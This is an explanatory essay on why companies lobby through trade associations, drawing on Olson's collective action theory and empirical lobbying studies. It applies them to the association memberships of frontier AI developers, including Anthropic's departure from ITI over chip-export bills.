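# Why corporations route political positions through trade associations

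## Trade associations, how they lobby, and which ones speak for AI companies

A trade association represents an industry to government and is funded mainly by its member companies' dues. It argues in its own name, so it can take positions that a member opposes or has never taken in public. In the late summer of 2026, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington association of technology companies, urged the Senate and House Armed Services Committees to remove three bills on chip exports from the annual defence policy bill. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, supported all three bills and left ITI over the dispute, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

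Google and OpenAI were also members of ITI. An ITI spokesperson said the letter reflected a broad consensus of the membership, which leaves it unclear whether either company pushed for it, went along with it or ignored it. This uncertainty comes with indirect lobbying, in which a company influences policy through a body it funds or belongs to rather than in its own name. Attributability, meaning how easily outsiders can trace a political position to a particular company, is high when the company signs a letter itself and much lower when its association does.

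Political scientists and management researchers have several explanations for why companies lobby through trade associations. Members share the cost, and unpopular positions reflect on the association instead of on them. The association also settles disagreements among its members before lobbying legislators. Another explanation is that the largest firms may control the association. How well each explanation fits depends on how associations raise money and make decisions.

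### Legal form, dues, boards and staff

Most US trade associations are non-profits under section 501(c)(6) of the federal tax code, which covers business leagues, chambers of commerce, boards of trade and professional football leagues. To qualify, an association must promote the common interests of a line of business rather than perform services for particular members, and it may not distribute its earnings to private owners. A 501(c)(6) organisation may make lobbying its main activity as long as the lobbying serves its members' common business interest, whereas a charity under section 501(c)(3) can lose its tax exemption if lobbying becomes a substantial part of its work. The form is open to associations of any size, including the Edina Chamber of Commerce in a Minneapolis suburb, which gets its money from member fees, sponsorships and events.

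Members can usually deduct their dues as a business expense, except for the part that pays for lobbying. The association must either estimate that part and tell its members, or pay a tax on it. The AI Alliance, an association for open AI development, prints such a notice beside its membership tiers, which separate companies of more than 100 people from start-ups and smaller firms. *Who Governs the Business Association?* (Egerod, Libgober and Thieme, 2026), which studied 2,532 US trade, business and commercial organisations listed in a directory, found that such tiers are typical and often leave a few large companies paying much of the budget.

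A board of directors, usually made up of executives from member companies, oversees a trade association. When five companies joined the Business Software Alliance (BSA) in late 2025, four of them each placed a senior lawyer on its board (BSA, 2025). Senior lawyers are common on these boards because the executive who runs a company's legal or government affairs is also the one who cares what the association tells Congress. Egerod and colleagues found that after four years most associations had lost a majority of their earlier directors, though some had not replaced the whole board after a decade.

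Some groups don't give their funders a board seat or a vote. Adam Kovacevich, a former head of policy at Google, launched the Chamber of Progress in 2021 with money from Google, Facebook, Amazon and others. He told Axios, in *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021), that the companies would not sit on the board or vote on policy. The group says in its National Law Review profile, *Chamber of Progress*, that partners have no veto and that it keeps to its principles when they disagree. This makes it harder to attribute one of its positions to a funder such as Google, but the group still depends on its funders' money, and a partner that dislikes a position can stop paying.

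Staff do the daily work, and there may be few of them. NetChoice lobbies Congress, testifies in statehouses across the country and sues states, and its *About Us* page lists twelve people besides one board member. One of the twelve manages relations with members.

### What associations do with the money

Much of trade associations' lobbying takes place in meetings with legislators, their aides and agency officials, which leave little public record. Written lobbying is easier to trace, because federal agencies invite comments on proposed rules and associations routinely file them. For example, on 8 September 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2026), urged the Federal Communications Commission to take a more targeted approach to its expanded list of supply-chain risks. Such comments take legal and technical work that a small member could hardly pay for alone.

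An association can use a letter to support a single company without naming it. In March 2026, during Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon, ITI wrote that it was concerned by reports that the department might designate a company a supply-chain risk because of a procurement dispute. The letter did not mention Anthropic, as Reuters noted in *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic's direct competitor, was an ITI member at the time. ITI could defend a principle that mattered to every government contractor without any member having to endorse a rival, so companies that lobby through associations are not always hiding something discreditable.

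Associations also testify. In March 2026, NetChoice (2026) gave a Connecticut committee several thousand words of testimony against a state AI bill, with legal citations, and closed with a notice that its views were not necessarily those of all its members. Legislators cannot assume that every member shares NetChoice's position. The *Cleland Declaration*, a sworn statement to a federal court in California by NetChoice's general counsel, Bartlett Cleland, names Snap as a member. Dataconomy reported that Snap has endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill that would put a duty of care on social media platforms, while NetChoice has opposed it.

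Trade associations spend some of their budget on persuading the public. NetChoice ran a project called Protect Online Voices to defend Section 230, the law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. Associations also use advertising, opinion polls and commissioned studies for similar purposes. CCIA has a litigation centre that files briefs and challenges laws in court, and a research centre that reported in 2026 that three in four American adults had used generative AI. A survey figure can be accurate and still be published because it helps the association's members. Lobbyists can show it to a legislator who is wondering how many constituents a new rule would affect.

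Competitors who coordinate ordinarily risk an antitrust suit, but the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after Supreme Court decisions of 1961 and 1965, lets them petition the government together, even for a law that would hurt a rival. The Court reasoned that the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, regulates business conduct, not politics, and that any other reading would conflict with the constitutional right to petition. The doctrine does not protect sham petitioning, such as a string of baseless lawsuits meant only to burden a competitor, or price agreements that members make at an association meeting.

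### What the public can see

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, an association that employs lobbyists must register and file quarterly reports with Congress. Each report gives the association's total spending on lobbying, rounded to the nearest $10,000. It also lists the issues the association lobbied on, often by bill number, and the chambers and agencies its lobbyists contacted. The filings also name the lobbyists and any government jobs they recently held. For example, one filing submitted in April shows that a lobbyist had worked for two members of the House (Clerk of the House of Representatives, 2026).

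An association filing a lobbying report does not have to state which side it took or which member wanted it to. ITI's reports can show that it lobbied on a chip bill and how much it spent in total that quarter, but not how much it spent on that bill or whether a chipmaker, a cloud company or an AI developer pushed for the lobbying. Associations may also choose between the Lobbying Disclosure Act's definition of lobbying and the tax code's. Only the tax code's definition covers state legislation and appeals to the general public, so two associations with identical activities can report different totals.

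Since 2007 the law has required a registrant to identify any organisation that contributes more than $5,000 to its lobbying in a quarter and actively participates in planning, supervising or controlling that lobbying. An association does not have to identify organisations that its public website already lists as members or contributors, unless they control the lobbying wholly or in major part. Where the rule applies, the disclosure shows that a company took part but not what it asked for.

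An association's annual tax return is also public, but it gives only revenue and senior staff pay, not the names of dues-payers. Egerod and colleagues say membership lists are often closely guarded. Some companies voluntarily disclose the associations they work with. Adobe, for example, publishes a list of the trade groups its policy staff work with, including BSA and the California Chamber of Commerce. Investors and journalists can use such a list to decide which associations to look into, but they usually can't trace the company's involvement further.

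Legislators sometimes release more information than the law requires because they want to show off their support. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* has 25 entries for the senator's plan and the accompanying SANDBOX Act, a bill to let AI companies apply for relief from federal rules. Meta and Microsoft are listed in their own names, as are ITI, NetChoice, TechNet and the US Chamber of Commerce. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are not listed, though each has had ties to at least one of the listed associations. Readers can infer little from their absence, since a company may stay off such a list because it dislikes the bill, prefers to let an association support it, or was never contacted by the senator's office.

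### Four kinds of body

BSA is a single-industry association whose members sell business software, so it can take detailed positions on matters that don't interest companies in other industries. The US Chamber of Commerce has members from every sector. They include local chambers and other industry associations as well as large corporations, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Expands Committee of 100 with Four Prominent Chamber Executives* (2026). A technology company can therefore be represented there both through its own membership and through an association that has joined, which makes it harder for outsiders to trace where a Chamber position on AI began. The Chamber also represents firms that buy AI, and they may want something quite different from the firms that sell it.

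A temporary coalition forms around one bill or hearing and needs no dues or board. In October 2026 the Software & Information Industry Association led a group letter on AI legislation before the New York City Council, which CCIA posted as *SIIA Led Coalition Letter on NYC Council AI Hearing*. Because organizations can easily sign or decline, a coalition's list of names is somewhat more informative than a permanent association's roster. But the signatories are often associations themselves, in which case the list doesn't identify the companies they represent.

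The Frontier Model Forum is a technical body that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic founded in July 2023 to work on safety research and good practice for the most capable AI models. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum's job is to develop shared methods, not to lobby on bills, so its membership is a poor guide to which companies are lobbying for what. Its work may still affect regulation, since a regulator short of expertise may well adopt the industry's methods. When Fortune (2023) covered the launch, one interviewee, Fagan, said that policymakers, not the companies advising them, were responsible for preventing undue influence.

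### Which associations the AI developers belong to

The five companies that matter most here are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. All are frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. But Google, Meta and Microsoft are much older than the AI boom and joined most of their associations over other issues, such as copyright, privacy or online speech.

Their ties to TechNet, a network of technology executives, show how patchy the evidence is. TechNet announced that Anthropic and OpenAI had joined in separate, undated statements. Its executive council includes Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs. The evidence for Meta is older. *Big Tech opposition to KOSA* (2024), by the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against the large platforms, cites TechNet's membership page as of January 2022. It also records TechNet offices in six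 state capitals, which are useful to a company concerned about state law.

OpenAI joined BSA in July 2024, according to an announcement, and MLex's *Business Software Alliance calls for US AI law 'preemption with precision'* names both OpenAI and Microsoft as members. CCIA says its full member list is public, but the entries below come from an archived copy of its home page from January 2021. The Consumer Technology Association, which runs the CES trade show, appears with Google and Meta on another Senate Commerce Committee *List of Supporting Organizations*, but this does not mean that either company is a member.

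| Association | Frontier AI developers with recorded ties | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| ITI | Google, OpenAI; Anthropic until it left in 2026 | Axios, 2026 |
| TechNet | Google | TechNet council page, 2026 |
| | Anthropic, OpenAI | TechNet announcements, undated |
| | Meta | Tech Oversight Project, citing January 2022 |
| CCIA | Google, Meta | CCIA, January 2021 |
| BSA | OpenAI | BSA, July 2024 |
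| | Microsoft | MLex, undated |
| NetChoice | Google, Meta | Cleland, court declaration |
| Chamber of Progress | Google, Meta, as non-voting partners | Axios, March 2021 |
| Consumer Technology Association | None confirmed | No dated membership record |
| US Chamber of Commerce | Unknown | No public member list |

A company missing from a row may still be a member, and some older entries may have lapsed. Microsoft has lobbied in Washington for decades, so its single entry probably reflects incomplete records.

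Google appears in five of the eight rows, more than any other company. A suspicious interpretation is that these memberships let Google have several organisations make the same argument to a legislator without its name attached. A more charitable one is that a firm with interests in advertising, cloud computing, phones and AI needs several associations to cover them, and will sometimes disagree with each. Membership records are consistent with both interpretations, as they would be for Meta or OpenAI.

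## Cost-sharing and free-riding in industry lobbying

The simplest reason for a company to lobby through a trade association is that members share the cost. But a company that doesn't join pays nothing and still benefits when the association wins. The economist Mancur Olson built a theory of interest groups on this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), and much of the later research on business lobbying is either based on his theory or critical of it.

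### Olson's argument

Suppose every firm in an industry wants a tariff on imports. If Congress passes one, all domestic producers can charge more, including those that didn't help fund the campaign for it. This benefit is a collective good, which Olson defines as one that nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of a group once one member has it. The defeat of a bill also fits this definition. A good is collective only for a particular group, and a tariff that helps producers may well hurt their customers.

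Only the firms that contribute to a lobbying campaign bear its costs, but other firms in the industry also benefit. A self-interested firm therefore compares its whole contribution with only its own share of the benefit. In an industry with many firms, that share is small, so firms contribute too little or nothing, even if they all think the campaign is worthwhile. Enjoying a collective good while leaving others to pay for it is called free-riding.

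Olson compares free-riding in industry lobbying to how firms choose their output in a competitive market. All the firms would earn more if they all produced less and the price rose. But a small firm that cuts its output alone loses sales and barely moves the price, so it keeps producing. In the same way, a small firm has little reason to pay dues to an association lobbying for a tariff, because its dues barely change the odds of getting one.

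Olson argues that in a large group nobody notices or reacts when one member stops contributing, so a firm need not keep paying for fear that others would follow it out. He adds that no major modern state has managed to support itself through voluntary contributions, despite its citizens' patriotism.

Firms want fewer rivals in their market because each sale goes to only one of them. When they lobby for a tariff, however, protecting one producer doesn't use up the protection available to others, so their association welcomes new members. This is why companies that compete for customers can still belong to the same association, as OpenAI and Anthropic did at ITI.

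### When one firm will pay for everyone

Suppose a lobbying campaign costs $10 million and is sure to win benefits worth $50 million to an industry. If one large firm would gain $25 million and 25 small firms would gain $1 million each, the large firm will run the campaign alone, because it comes out $15 million ahead even if nobody else contributes.

If the same $50 million were divided among 50 firms, each would gain $1 million. Dues of $200,000 per firm would cover the $10 million campaign and leave every firm $800,000 better off. But no firm would fund the campaign alone, and each has a reason to withhold its dues. If one firm kept its $200,000, the other 49 could make up the difference for about $4,000 each. If every firm reasons this way, none contributes and the campaign goes unfunded.

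According to Olson, a firm will pay for lobbying alone if its share of the group's gain is larger than the cost divided by that gain. If lobbying costs 20% of the gain, a large firm with a 50% share will pay alone, but a firm with a 2% share in an industry of equal-sized firms will not.

Firms also have to decide how much to lobby. A firm keeps spending until its marginal benefit, meaning what it gains from a little more lobbying, falls to the marginal cost. In Olson's notation, *T* is the amount of the collective good, *V* is its value to the whole group, *C* is its cost and *F* is the firm's share of the value. The firm stops where

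*F* × d*V*/d*T* = d*C*/d*T*

The group does best to stop where d*V*/d*T* = d*C*/d*T*, which is where the firms' combined marginal benefit equals the marginal cost. Because *F* is less than one, a firm acting alone stops before that point.

For example, suppose the large firm has won its $25 million and could spend another $5 million to widen the exemption, which would be worth a further $8 million to the industry. The firm would receive only half of that, $4 million, so it declines, although the industry as a whole would have gained $3 million. If the large firm paid $2.5 million and each small firm paid $100,000, they would all gain. Olson shows that voluntary contributions reach the level that is best for the group only when members share the extra costs in the same proportion as the extra benefits, as they do here. Under any other split, some member would have to pay more for additional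 lobbying than it would gain, and would decline to contribute more.

### Privileged groups and the "exploitation" of large firms

Olson calls a group privileged if at least one member gains enough from the collective good to pay for it alone. Such a group may not need an association. In a somewhat larger group, no member will pay alone, but each can see whether the others are contributing, and the group may or may not obtain the good. In a very large group, nobody's contribution is noticeable, so Olson expects no voluntary lobbying.

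In a privileged group, the biggest members bear the cost of lobbying. In the example, the large firm pays the entire cost but receives half of the benefit, while the 25 small firms collect $25 million without paying anything. Olson calls this a tendency toward the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he says he intends no moral judgement. He thought it might help explain why large countries pay a disproportionate share of NATO's costs.

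The large firm can't do much about small firms free-riding on its lobbying. It could threaten to lobby less unless they contribute, but it would lose more than they would if it followed through, so they have little reason to believe the threat.

Several large firms can also leave lobbying unfunded if each waits for another to pay. Olson doubted that this would last indefinitely. In a later dictionary entry, *Collective action* (2008), he argued that two large firms with equal stakes would have reason to keep bargaining until they reached the best result for both. But bargaining takes time, and an industry facing a vote next month may not have enough.

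Olson used the theory to explain why business was so much better organised than consumers or taxpayers. Most industries contained few firms. He cited figures from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider showing that 153 of 421 trade associations in metal products had fewer than 20 members. Another political scientist, V. O. Key, had found that a handful of members bore nearly half the cost in almost half of all trade associations. But Olson considered business as a whole a very large group with the usual free-rider problem, and thought this made national bodies such as the US Chamber of Commerce weaker than their reputation suggested.

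### Selective benefits

Olson argued that the large groups that do lobby attract members with selective benefits, which are services that only paying members receive. In his account, lobbying is a by-product of selling these services. The American Medical Association gave doctors a medical journal and help against malpractice suits, and their dues also paid for its lobbyists. University professors got their journals from separate scholarly societies, so their own association had less to sell and, in Olson's view, less political power. Labour unions could go further and make membership a condition of employment.

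Trade associations also sell services, which helps them pay for lobbying. Olson mentions trade statistics, credit references on customers, help with collecting debts and technical research. Suppose the association in the industry of 50 equal firms charges each member $300,000, of which $200,000 goes to the campaign and $100,000 to market data. A firm expects to benefit from the campaign whether it joins or not, so it will join only if the data alone is worth more than $300,000 to it.

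A data company could sell the same figures for $100,000 and take the association's customers, so the association needs some advantage that an ordinary seller lacks. Olson thought such advantages were fairly common, since few markets are perfectly competitive and an association's political work can earn it goodwill or favourable treatment that helps its commercial side. Members may also be the only source of the data, and may refuse to give it to anyone else.

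Evidence from today's associations fits this account fairly well. Egerod and colleagues matched only 733 of 1,695 US business associations to any federal lobbying registration between 1998 and 2019. Some of the others may have lobbied state governments or done too little lobbying to register. Still, many firms seem to pay dues to associations that mainly do something other than lobby Congress.

Selective benefits also allow an association's positions to differ from what its members want. Olson noted that members who dislike an organisation's policies may stay because they want its services. A company's dues are therefore weak evidence that it agrees with the association's lobbying.

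### Members who join for political reasons

The political scientist Terry Moe, in *The Organization of Interests*, objected that Olson assumed members were better informed and more narrowly motivated than they are. Some members join because they want the policy and believe their contribution will help get it, and they may overestimate how much it helps.

A firm that would gain $1 million from successful lobbying and faces dues of $200,000 will pay if it believes that its dues raise the chance of success by more than 20 percentage points. If the chance rises in proportion to the association's budget, the firm's 2% share of the money adds two points, worth $20,000. The firm would therefore have to overestimate its influence tenfold to think the dues worth paying.

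A small business owner who regularly hears from the association that every member counts could perhaps overestimate how much their own contribution matters. A company with its own lobbyists, who have seen how bills pass and fail, is less likely to make that mistake. But a large company may be right to think its contribution matters. If it supplies half of the campaign's money, that contribution can decide the outcome. For such members, Moe's objection leads back to Olson's own point about privileged groups, that a firm with enough at stake has reason to pay.

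According to Moe's argument, a firm that joined a trade association for its services can put up with lobbying it dislikes, but one that joined for the politics has much less reason to stay when the association works against it. The association therefore has to listen to the politically motivated firm or risk losing that firm's dues.

### Large firms that could lobby alone

Large companies belong to many trade associations, even though they could afford their own campaigns. *Chapter 9 Interest Groups*, a textbook chapter, reports that General Electric belonged to more than eighty in the 1980s, citing research by Kay Schlozman and John Tierney. It's not obvious why a firm that would pay for the lobbying anyway needs an association.

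Olson's partial answer was that a privileged group may still organise to spread the cost or to lobby more than one member would alone. The large firm in the example would much rather pay $5 million than $10 million. It cannot threaten the small firms into contributing, but an association can collect dues from them by selling them services. In a model by Larrain and Prufer, firms that are larger or have more profit at stake also have stronger incentives to join.

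Dues typically don't seem to rise in proportion to what members stand to gain. Among the associations for which Egerod and colleagues could calculate it, the median ratio between the highest and lowest dues was about 3.8 to 1. At that ratio, a firm that gains 25 times as much as the smallest member pays at most about 3.8 times as much, if it pays only the published dues. The average ratio is much higher, at 37 to 1, because a few associations have extremely steep scales. Associations with larger budgets tend to have steeper scales.

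A large firm might join a trade association to save money, but this could be the main reason only if membership replaced much of the firm's own lobbying.

### The weak effect of concentration

A testable prediction of Olson's theory is that an industry in which a few firms make most of the sales can fund lobbying more easily than one with hundreds of small firms, because each big firm gets a larger share of the benefits.

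Egerod and colleagues compared trade associations' budgets with the concentration of the industries they serve. A 1% increase in concentration was associated with a budget about 0.11% larger. At that rate, an industry twice as concentrated as another would have an association budget only about 8% larger. The relationship is statistically significant and in the direction Olson would expect, but it's too weak to explain much of the variation in association budgets.

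Olson's defenders can fairly answer that association budgets are a poor test of his theory, because those budgets also cover conferences and market data, and because a big firm in a concentrated industry may lobby by itself. Bombardini and Trebbi did find in *Competition and Political Organization* that firms in concentrated sectors lobby more on their own, while firms in competitive sectors lobby more through associations.

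Studies that look directly at firms' political activity have also found little support for the theory that market concentration makes firms more active. Hansen, Mitchell and Drope, in *The Logic of Private and Collective Action* (2005), reviewed 15 earlier studies, and only four gave the theory even mixed support. They then examined large US companies and foreign investors in the 1999–2000 election cycle, counting lobbying as well as campaign money. They tried several definitions of each firm's market, in case earlier researchers had defined it badly, and still found little support.

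The result also holds outside the United States. Barber, Pierskalla and Weschle (2014), in *Lobbying and the collective action problem*, used World Bank surveys of tens of thousands of firms in up to 74 countries. They found that industry concentration had no consistent effect on whether a firm lobbied or joined a business association. This null result held across a large number of combinations of control variables.

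Hansen and colleagues suggest that firms often lobby for private goods, such as a government contract or relief from a particular regulator's decision. A firm that wants a contract for itself has no free-rider problem, whatever the structure of its industry. This explains why there is more business lobbying than Olson's theory predicts. But it also makes it harder to explain why firms join trade associations, since a company is unlikely to ask its competitors to help it win a contract at their expense.

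### Frontier AI developers

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft look a lot like a privileged group. There are few of them, and a single law on AI models could cost any one of them far more than lobbying does. The median association in Egerod and colleagues' data had a total budget of about $1.07 million, which any of the five could pay alone.

Olson's condition depends on what a firm stands to gain, not just on whether it can pay. If a $10 million campaign against a state bill would save each of the five developers $20 million, any of them would be willing to pay for it alone. Splitting the cost equally would reduce each developer's share to $2 million, saving $8 million for a developer that would otherwise have paid for everything. That saving may be a real part of why these companies join.

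There is little sign that trade association membership replaces companies' own lobbying. Meta and Microsoft backed Senator Cruz's AI framework in their own names alongside several trade associations, and Anthropic supported the chip bills itself while it was still a member of ITI. A company that pays both its own lobbyists and association dues doesn't avoid the cost of lobbying, though it may get more lobbying for its money.

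A developer that mainly wanted to save money would often do better by staying out of a trade association. If ITI persuades the Pentagon to be more careful about calling companies supply-chain risks, Anthropic will benefit as much as any member, even though it no longer pays dues. The same would hold for Google or OpenAI if they left.

Selective benefits probably explain more. A company that wants early warning of state AI bills may find it cheaper to rely on TechNet's state offices than to hire staff in each capital. This matters most for OpenAI and Anthropic. The three older companies have had longer to build their own policy staff, so they are more likely to be paying for things they can't easily produce themselves, such as contacts with other industries or a say in what the association tells legislators.

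The cost-sharing theory does not apply to the chip dispute. The removal of the three bills was a loss for Anthropic, and a firm does not benefit from splitting the cost of a campaign it wants to fail. Whatever services ITI provided were evidently not enough to keep Anthropic as a member.

Sharing costs therefore can't be the main reason that these five companies belong to trade associations. They have enough money and interest at stake to lobby alone, and they do so when it suits them. They may also want an association to make the argument because it gives them cover for an unpopular position, or because it can claim to represent a whole industry. These reasons don't explain whose position the association takes when its members disagree.

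## When firms lobby alone and when they lobby together

A company that wants something from government can stay silent, lobby in its own name, leave the lobbying to a trade association, or lobby both ways. A company that hires an outside lobbying firm is still lobbying alone, because it directs the lobbyists. Hansen and colleagues found that only 44% of the large companies in their sample reported lobbying spending of their own, although associations presumably spoke for some of the rest.

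Mancur Olson's theory mainly predicts how much an industry will lobby. It is less useful for predicting whether firms will lobby alone or together, since a free-rider can leave the work to one big competitor as easily as to an association. Later researchers have studied this choice by comparing industries, regulatory issues and laws.

### Tariffs for one product or for a whole industry

Bombardini and Trebbi model an industry with two domestic firms that make different versions of a product. Each faces a foreign competitor that makes an identical version at the same cost. Without a tariff, this competition pushes the price down to cost and the domestic firm earns no profit. A tariff makes the foreign version more expensive, so the domestic firm can raise its price by the amount of the tariff and still keep imports out.

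The firms first decide whether to form an association. If they don't, each offers the government lobbying in return for a tariff on its own product. If they do, both contribute to the association, which asks for a single tariff covering both products. The government cares about general welfare, which tariffs reduce, but it also values what lobbyists provide, such as information and help with drafting. It accepts an offer if the lobbying makes up for the harm.

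Whether the firms lobby alone or together depends on how readily customers switch between the two domestic products. Suppose each firm sells 100 units and a tariff lets it raise its price by $10. If the products are very different, a firm that gets a tariff only on its own product might lose 10 sales and earn $900 from the increase. If they are close substitutes, it might lose 80 sales, mostly to the other domestic firm, whose price hasn't changed, and earn only $200. A tariff on both products gives customers no reason to switch between them, so each firm might earn $900.

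When two firms lobby together, each free-rides on the other, as Olson described. Both contribute too little, so the association obtains a lower tariff than would be best for the two combined. Firms with very different products gain nothing from each other's protection, so they do better lobbying alone. As the products become more alike, the advantage of raising both prices at once grows, and past a certain threshold it outweighs the free-riding.

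The effect of industry concentration on whether firms lobby together is harder to predict. In a 2009 version of their paper, Bombardini and Trebbi allow for more than two firms and find effects in both directions. In a crowded industry, a firm that raises its price alone can lose customers to more competitors, which favours lobbying through an association. But free-riding within the association also gets worse as the number of firms grows. Which effect is stronger depends on the industry.

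### Which industries lobby through associations

To test the model, Bombardini and Trebbi collected US federal lobbying reports from 1999 to 2001 and calculated individual firms' share of each industry's spending on trade lobbying. The average was 67%, but few industries were close to it. Firms accounted for more than 90% of spending in roughly half of the industries, and associations accounted for more than 90% in another 15–20%.

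Individual firms' share of lobbying spending was about 4 to 6 percentage points higher in industries with the least substitutable products than in other industries. The paper emphasises a much larger estimate of 18 to 28 points. That estimate measures an underlying tendency to lobby alone, which the statistical model allows to keep rising even after firms do all of an industry's lobbying themselves, as they did in about 40% of the industries compared. The smaller estimate is a better guide to the difference in actual spending.

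The relationship is also less steady than in the model, as industries in the middle third for substitutability relied on associations more than those with the most similar products. In *Firms and Trade Policy Lobbying in the European Union*, Hanegraaff (2023) nevertheless found a similar pattern in meetings with the EU's trade commissioner and senior trade officials, with firms from industries with differentiated products more likely to lobby alone.

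In the US data, firms in concentrated industries tended to lobby alone, but this tendency weakened when Bombardini and Trebbi also accounted for how substitutable the firms' products were. The tendency still conflicts with a simple reading of Olson, under which industries with many competing firms should find it hardest to sustain an association.

But Bombardini and Trebbi measured the associations' share of lobbying, not the amount, and a well-funded association can have a low share because the largest firms also lobby for themselves. Their finding is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that free-riding determines whether firms lobby alone or together than against Olson's account of how much lobbying takes place. Hart (2003), in *Political Representation in Concentrated Industries*, concluded from case studies of IBM, Intel, Microsoft, America Online and Cisco that Olson's view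 had some merit but could not by itself explain the politics of concentrated industries.

Industries that lobbied more through associations also had higher tariffs and other trade barriers. Perhaps legislators find it easier to help an industry whose members agree, since they don't have to take sides. However, firms may also agree more easily when their industry has an unusually strong case for protection, and Bombardini and Trebbi leave the reason open.

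### Narrow laws and broad laws

The tariff model doesn't fit every benefit a firm might seek. A tariff helps a firm by letting it charge more, which is of little use if its customers leave. A tax break instead reduces the firm's costs, and a firm with close competitors may gain a lot from being the only one to get it, because it can then undercut them. But legislators can't easily write a tax break that covers one firm and excludes an almost identical one.

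*Lobbying with the Competition*, by Adam Olson, Tice and Weaver, compares lobbying on two US tax laws. The 2004 law was fairly narrow. It included a deduction for domestic production and a tax holiday for companies that brought foreign earnings home. Starbucks successfully lobbied to qualify for the deduction because of how it roasted its coffee beans, while its competitors did not qualify. The main provision of the 2017 law cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%, which applied to almost every company.

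The sample included 4,245 firms for 2004 and 2,741 for 2017. The researchers measured how different each firm was from others in its industry, using its share of domestic sales and the product descriptions in its annual report. In 2004, more distinctive firms spent more on their own tax lobbying and less through associations. In 2017, distinctiveness had significantly less effect on firms' own lobbying. These results fit the idea that firms lobby alone mainly when they can get something their competitors can't.

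Lobbying through associations did not vary with the breadth of the law in the same way. Adam Olson and colleagues suggest that companies may not reconsider their memberships every time a new bill appears. Their measure was also rough. It divided each association's tax lobbying equally among the companies with executives on its board, so a company that paid dues but had no director there counted as spending nothing.

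Much else changed in the thirteen years between the laws, so the researchers also looked for narrow provisions within the broad law and broad provisions within the narrow one. Among 118 food, drink and tobacco companies in 2017, some of which stood to gain from a cut in alcohol taxes, distinctive firms lobbied alone slightly more, with a correlation of only about 0.15. Among makers of capital goods in 2004, most of which clearly qualified for the production deduction, there was no significant relationship between distinctiveness and lobbying alone. These checks weakly support the explanation. The journal version, Olson, Tice and Weaver (2026), *Firm Differentiation and Tax Lobbying Decisions*, uses only the 2004 law, so the finding on narrow laws is better supported than the comparison with broad ones.

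### Shared interests and confidential information

Spending data rarely show what a firm had at stake on a particular issue. De Figueiredo and Tiller (2000), in *The Structure and Conduct of Corporate Lobbying*, got closer to measuring this by studying lobbying at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which requires lobbyists to report their contacts with its officials. They examined 823 contacts on 101 issues in early 1998. A regulator and a telecommunications lawyer rated each issue from 1 to 5 on several questions, including how closely firms' interests aligned and how much confidential information a firm would have to share with an association. Another regulator checked some of the ratings.

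Large firms, which the study defined as members of the Fortune 1000, relied more on associations when their interests coincided. They also did so when others could easily free-ride on the result, though the researchers had made no prediction about this. The reason may be that a firm that can't keep a benefit to itself at least wants others to help pay for it.

Large firms preferred to lobby alone when an issue involved confidential information. A one-point increase in an issue's confidentiality rating made it 24 percentage points more likely that no association lobbied on it. Association staff work for all the members, so a firm that tells them about its future prices or its plans to enter a market risks informing its competitors. Firms were more willing to use an association if they would have to reveal the information to the regulator anyway.

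Some firms dealt with the risk by lobbying less. A 1% increase in the confidentiality rating was associated with 1.4% fewer contacts on behalf of large firms and 2.9% fewer on behalf of small ones. Small firms otherwise showed no clear pattern. Many of them probably can't afford their own lobbyists, so they either lobby through an association or don't lobby at all.

Large firms were no more likely to lobby alone when an issue offered them unique benefits. This fits poorly with the tax study and with the suggestion by Hansen and colleagues that firms often lobby for private goods. The ratings may partly explain the result, because issues that scored high on unique benefits tended to score low on free-riding, and the two effects are hard to separate with only 101 issues. A firm may also lobby for the general policy through its association while asking the regulator directly for something extra,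 which would increase both kinds of lobbying.

### Multinationals and domestic firms in the EU

The FCC study covers one agency over a few months, but evidence from the European Union suggests that disagreement matters more widely. Hanegraaff, Poletti and Aizenberg (2023), in *Economic globalization and the fracturing of business interest representation*, argue that globalisation divides industries, because a multinational with factories abroad often wants different trade rules and regulations from a domestic firm in the same business. An association then struggles to find a position that suits both.

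One study covers almost 14,000 lobbying contacts between business organisations and senior staff of the European Commission from 2014 to 2019. The predicted share of contacts made by individual firms was 42% in industries with few multinationals operating outside the EU and 65% in industries with the most. Firms also made up a larger share of contacts from countries that were more integrated into the world economy.

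Multinational activity within the EU had no significant effect on whether firms lobbied alone. Companies that operate only there face largely the same tariffs and regulations as domestic firms, so they have less to disagree about. This supports the argument that disagreement leads firms to lobby alone, over the possibility that multinationals do so simply because they are usually large and can afford to. However, Hanegraaff and colleagues did not measure what any of the firms wanted.

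### Whether firms have displaced associations

If globalisation pushes firms to lobby alone, business associations should account for a shrinking share of lobbying. Earlier research cited by the EU study estimated that their share of EU lobbying fell from 49% in 2008 to 33% in 2018, while individual firms' share rose from 26% to 41%. Many scholars have described a similar shift in the United States since the 1970s.

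*The Evolution of Firm Lobbying in American Politics* (Hanegraaff, Aizenberg and Valeeva, *British Journal of Political Science*, 2026) analyses about 180,000 instances of lobbying from 1999 to 2018, drawn from random samples of each year's federal lobbying records. Firms accounted for about 45% of the activity and business associations for about 20%, and these shares hardly changed over the period. Firms also did not become more central in the network of organisations lobbying on the same issues.

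The American sample contained almost five times as many firms as associations, so the average association was about twice as active as the average firm. Companies evidently haven't abandoned associations for their own lobbyists. But the shares could also stay level if some companies moved toward lobbying alone while others moved away from it. The records use broad categories such as taxation and defence, which could hide a shift on a particular subject. The data also end before most AI legislation.

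### What lobbying records leave out

Most of these studies infer why firms lobby from how much they spend or whom they contact. When a company lobbies on the same tax bill as its association, lobbying reports don't show whether it is supporting the association, asking for an extra clause or trying to defeat the association's position, because they don't record which side anyone took.

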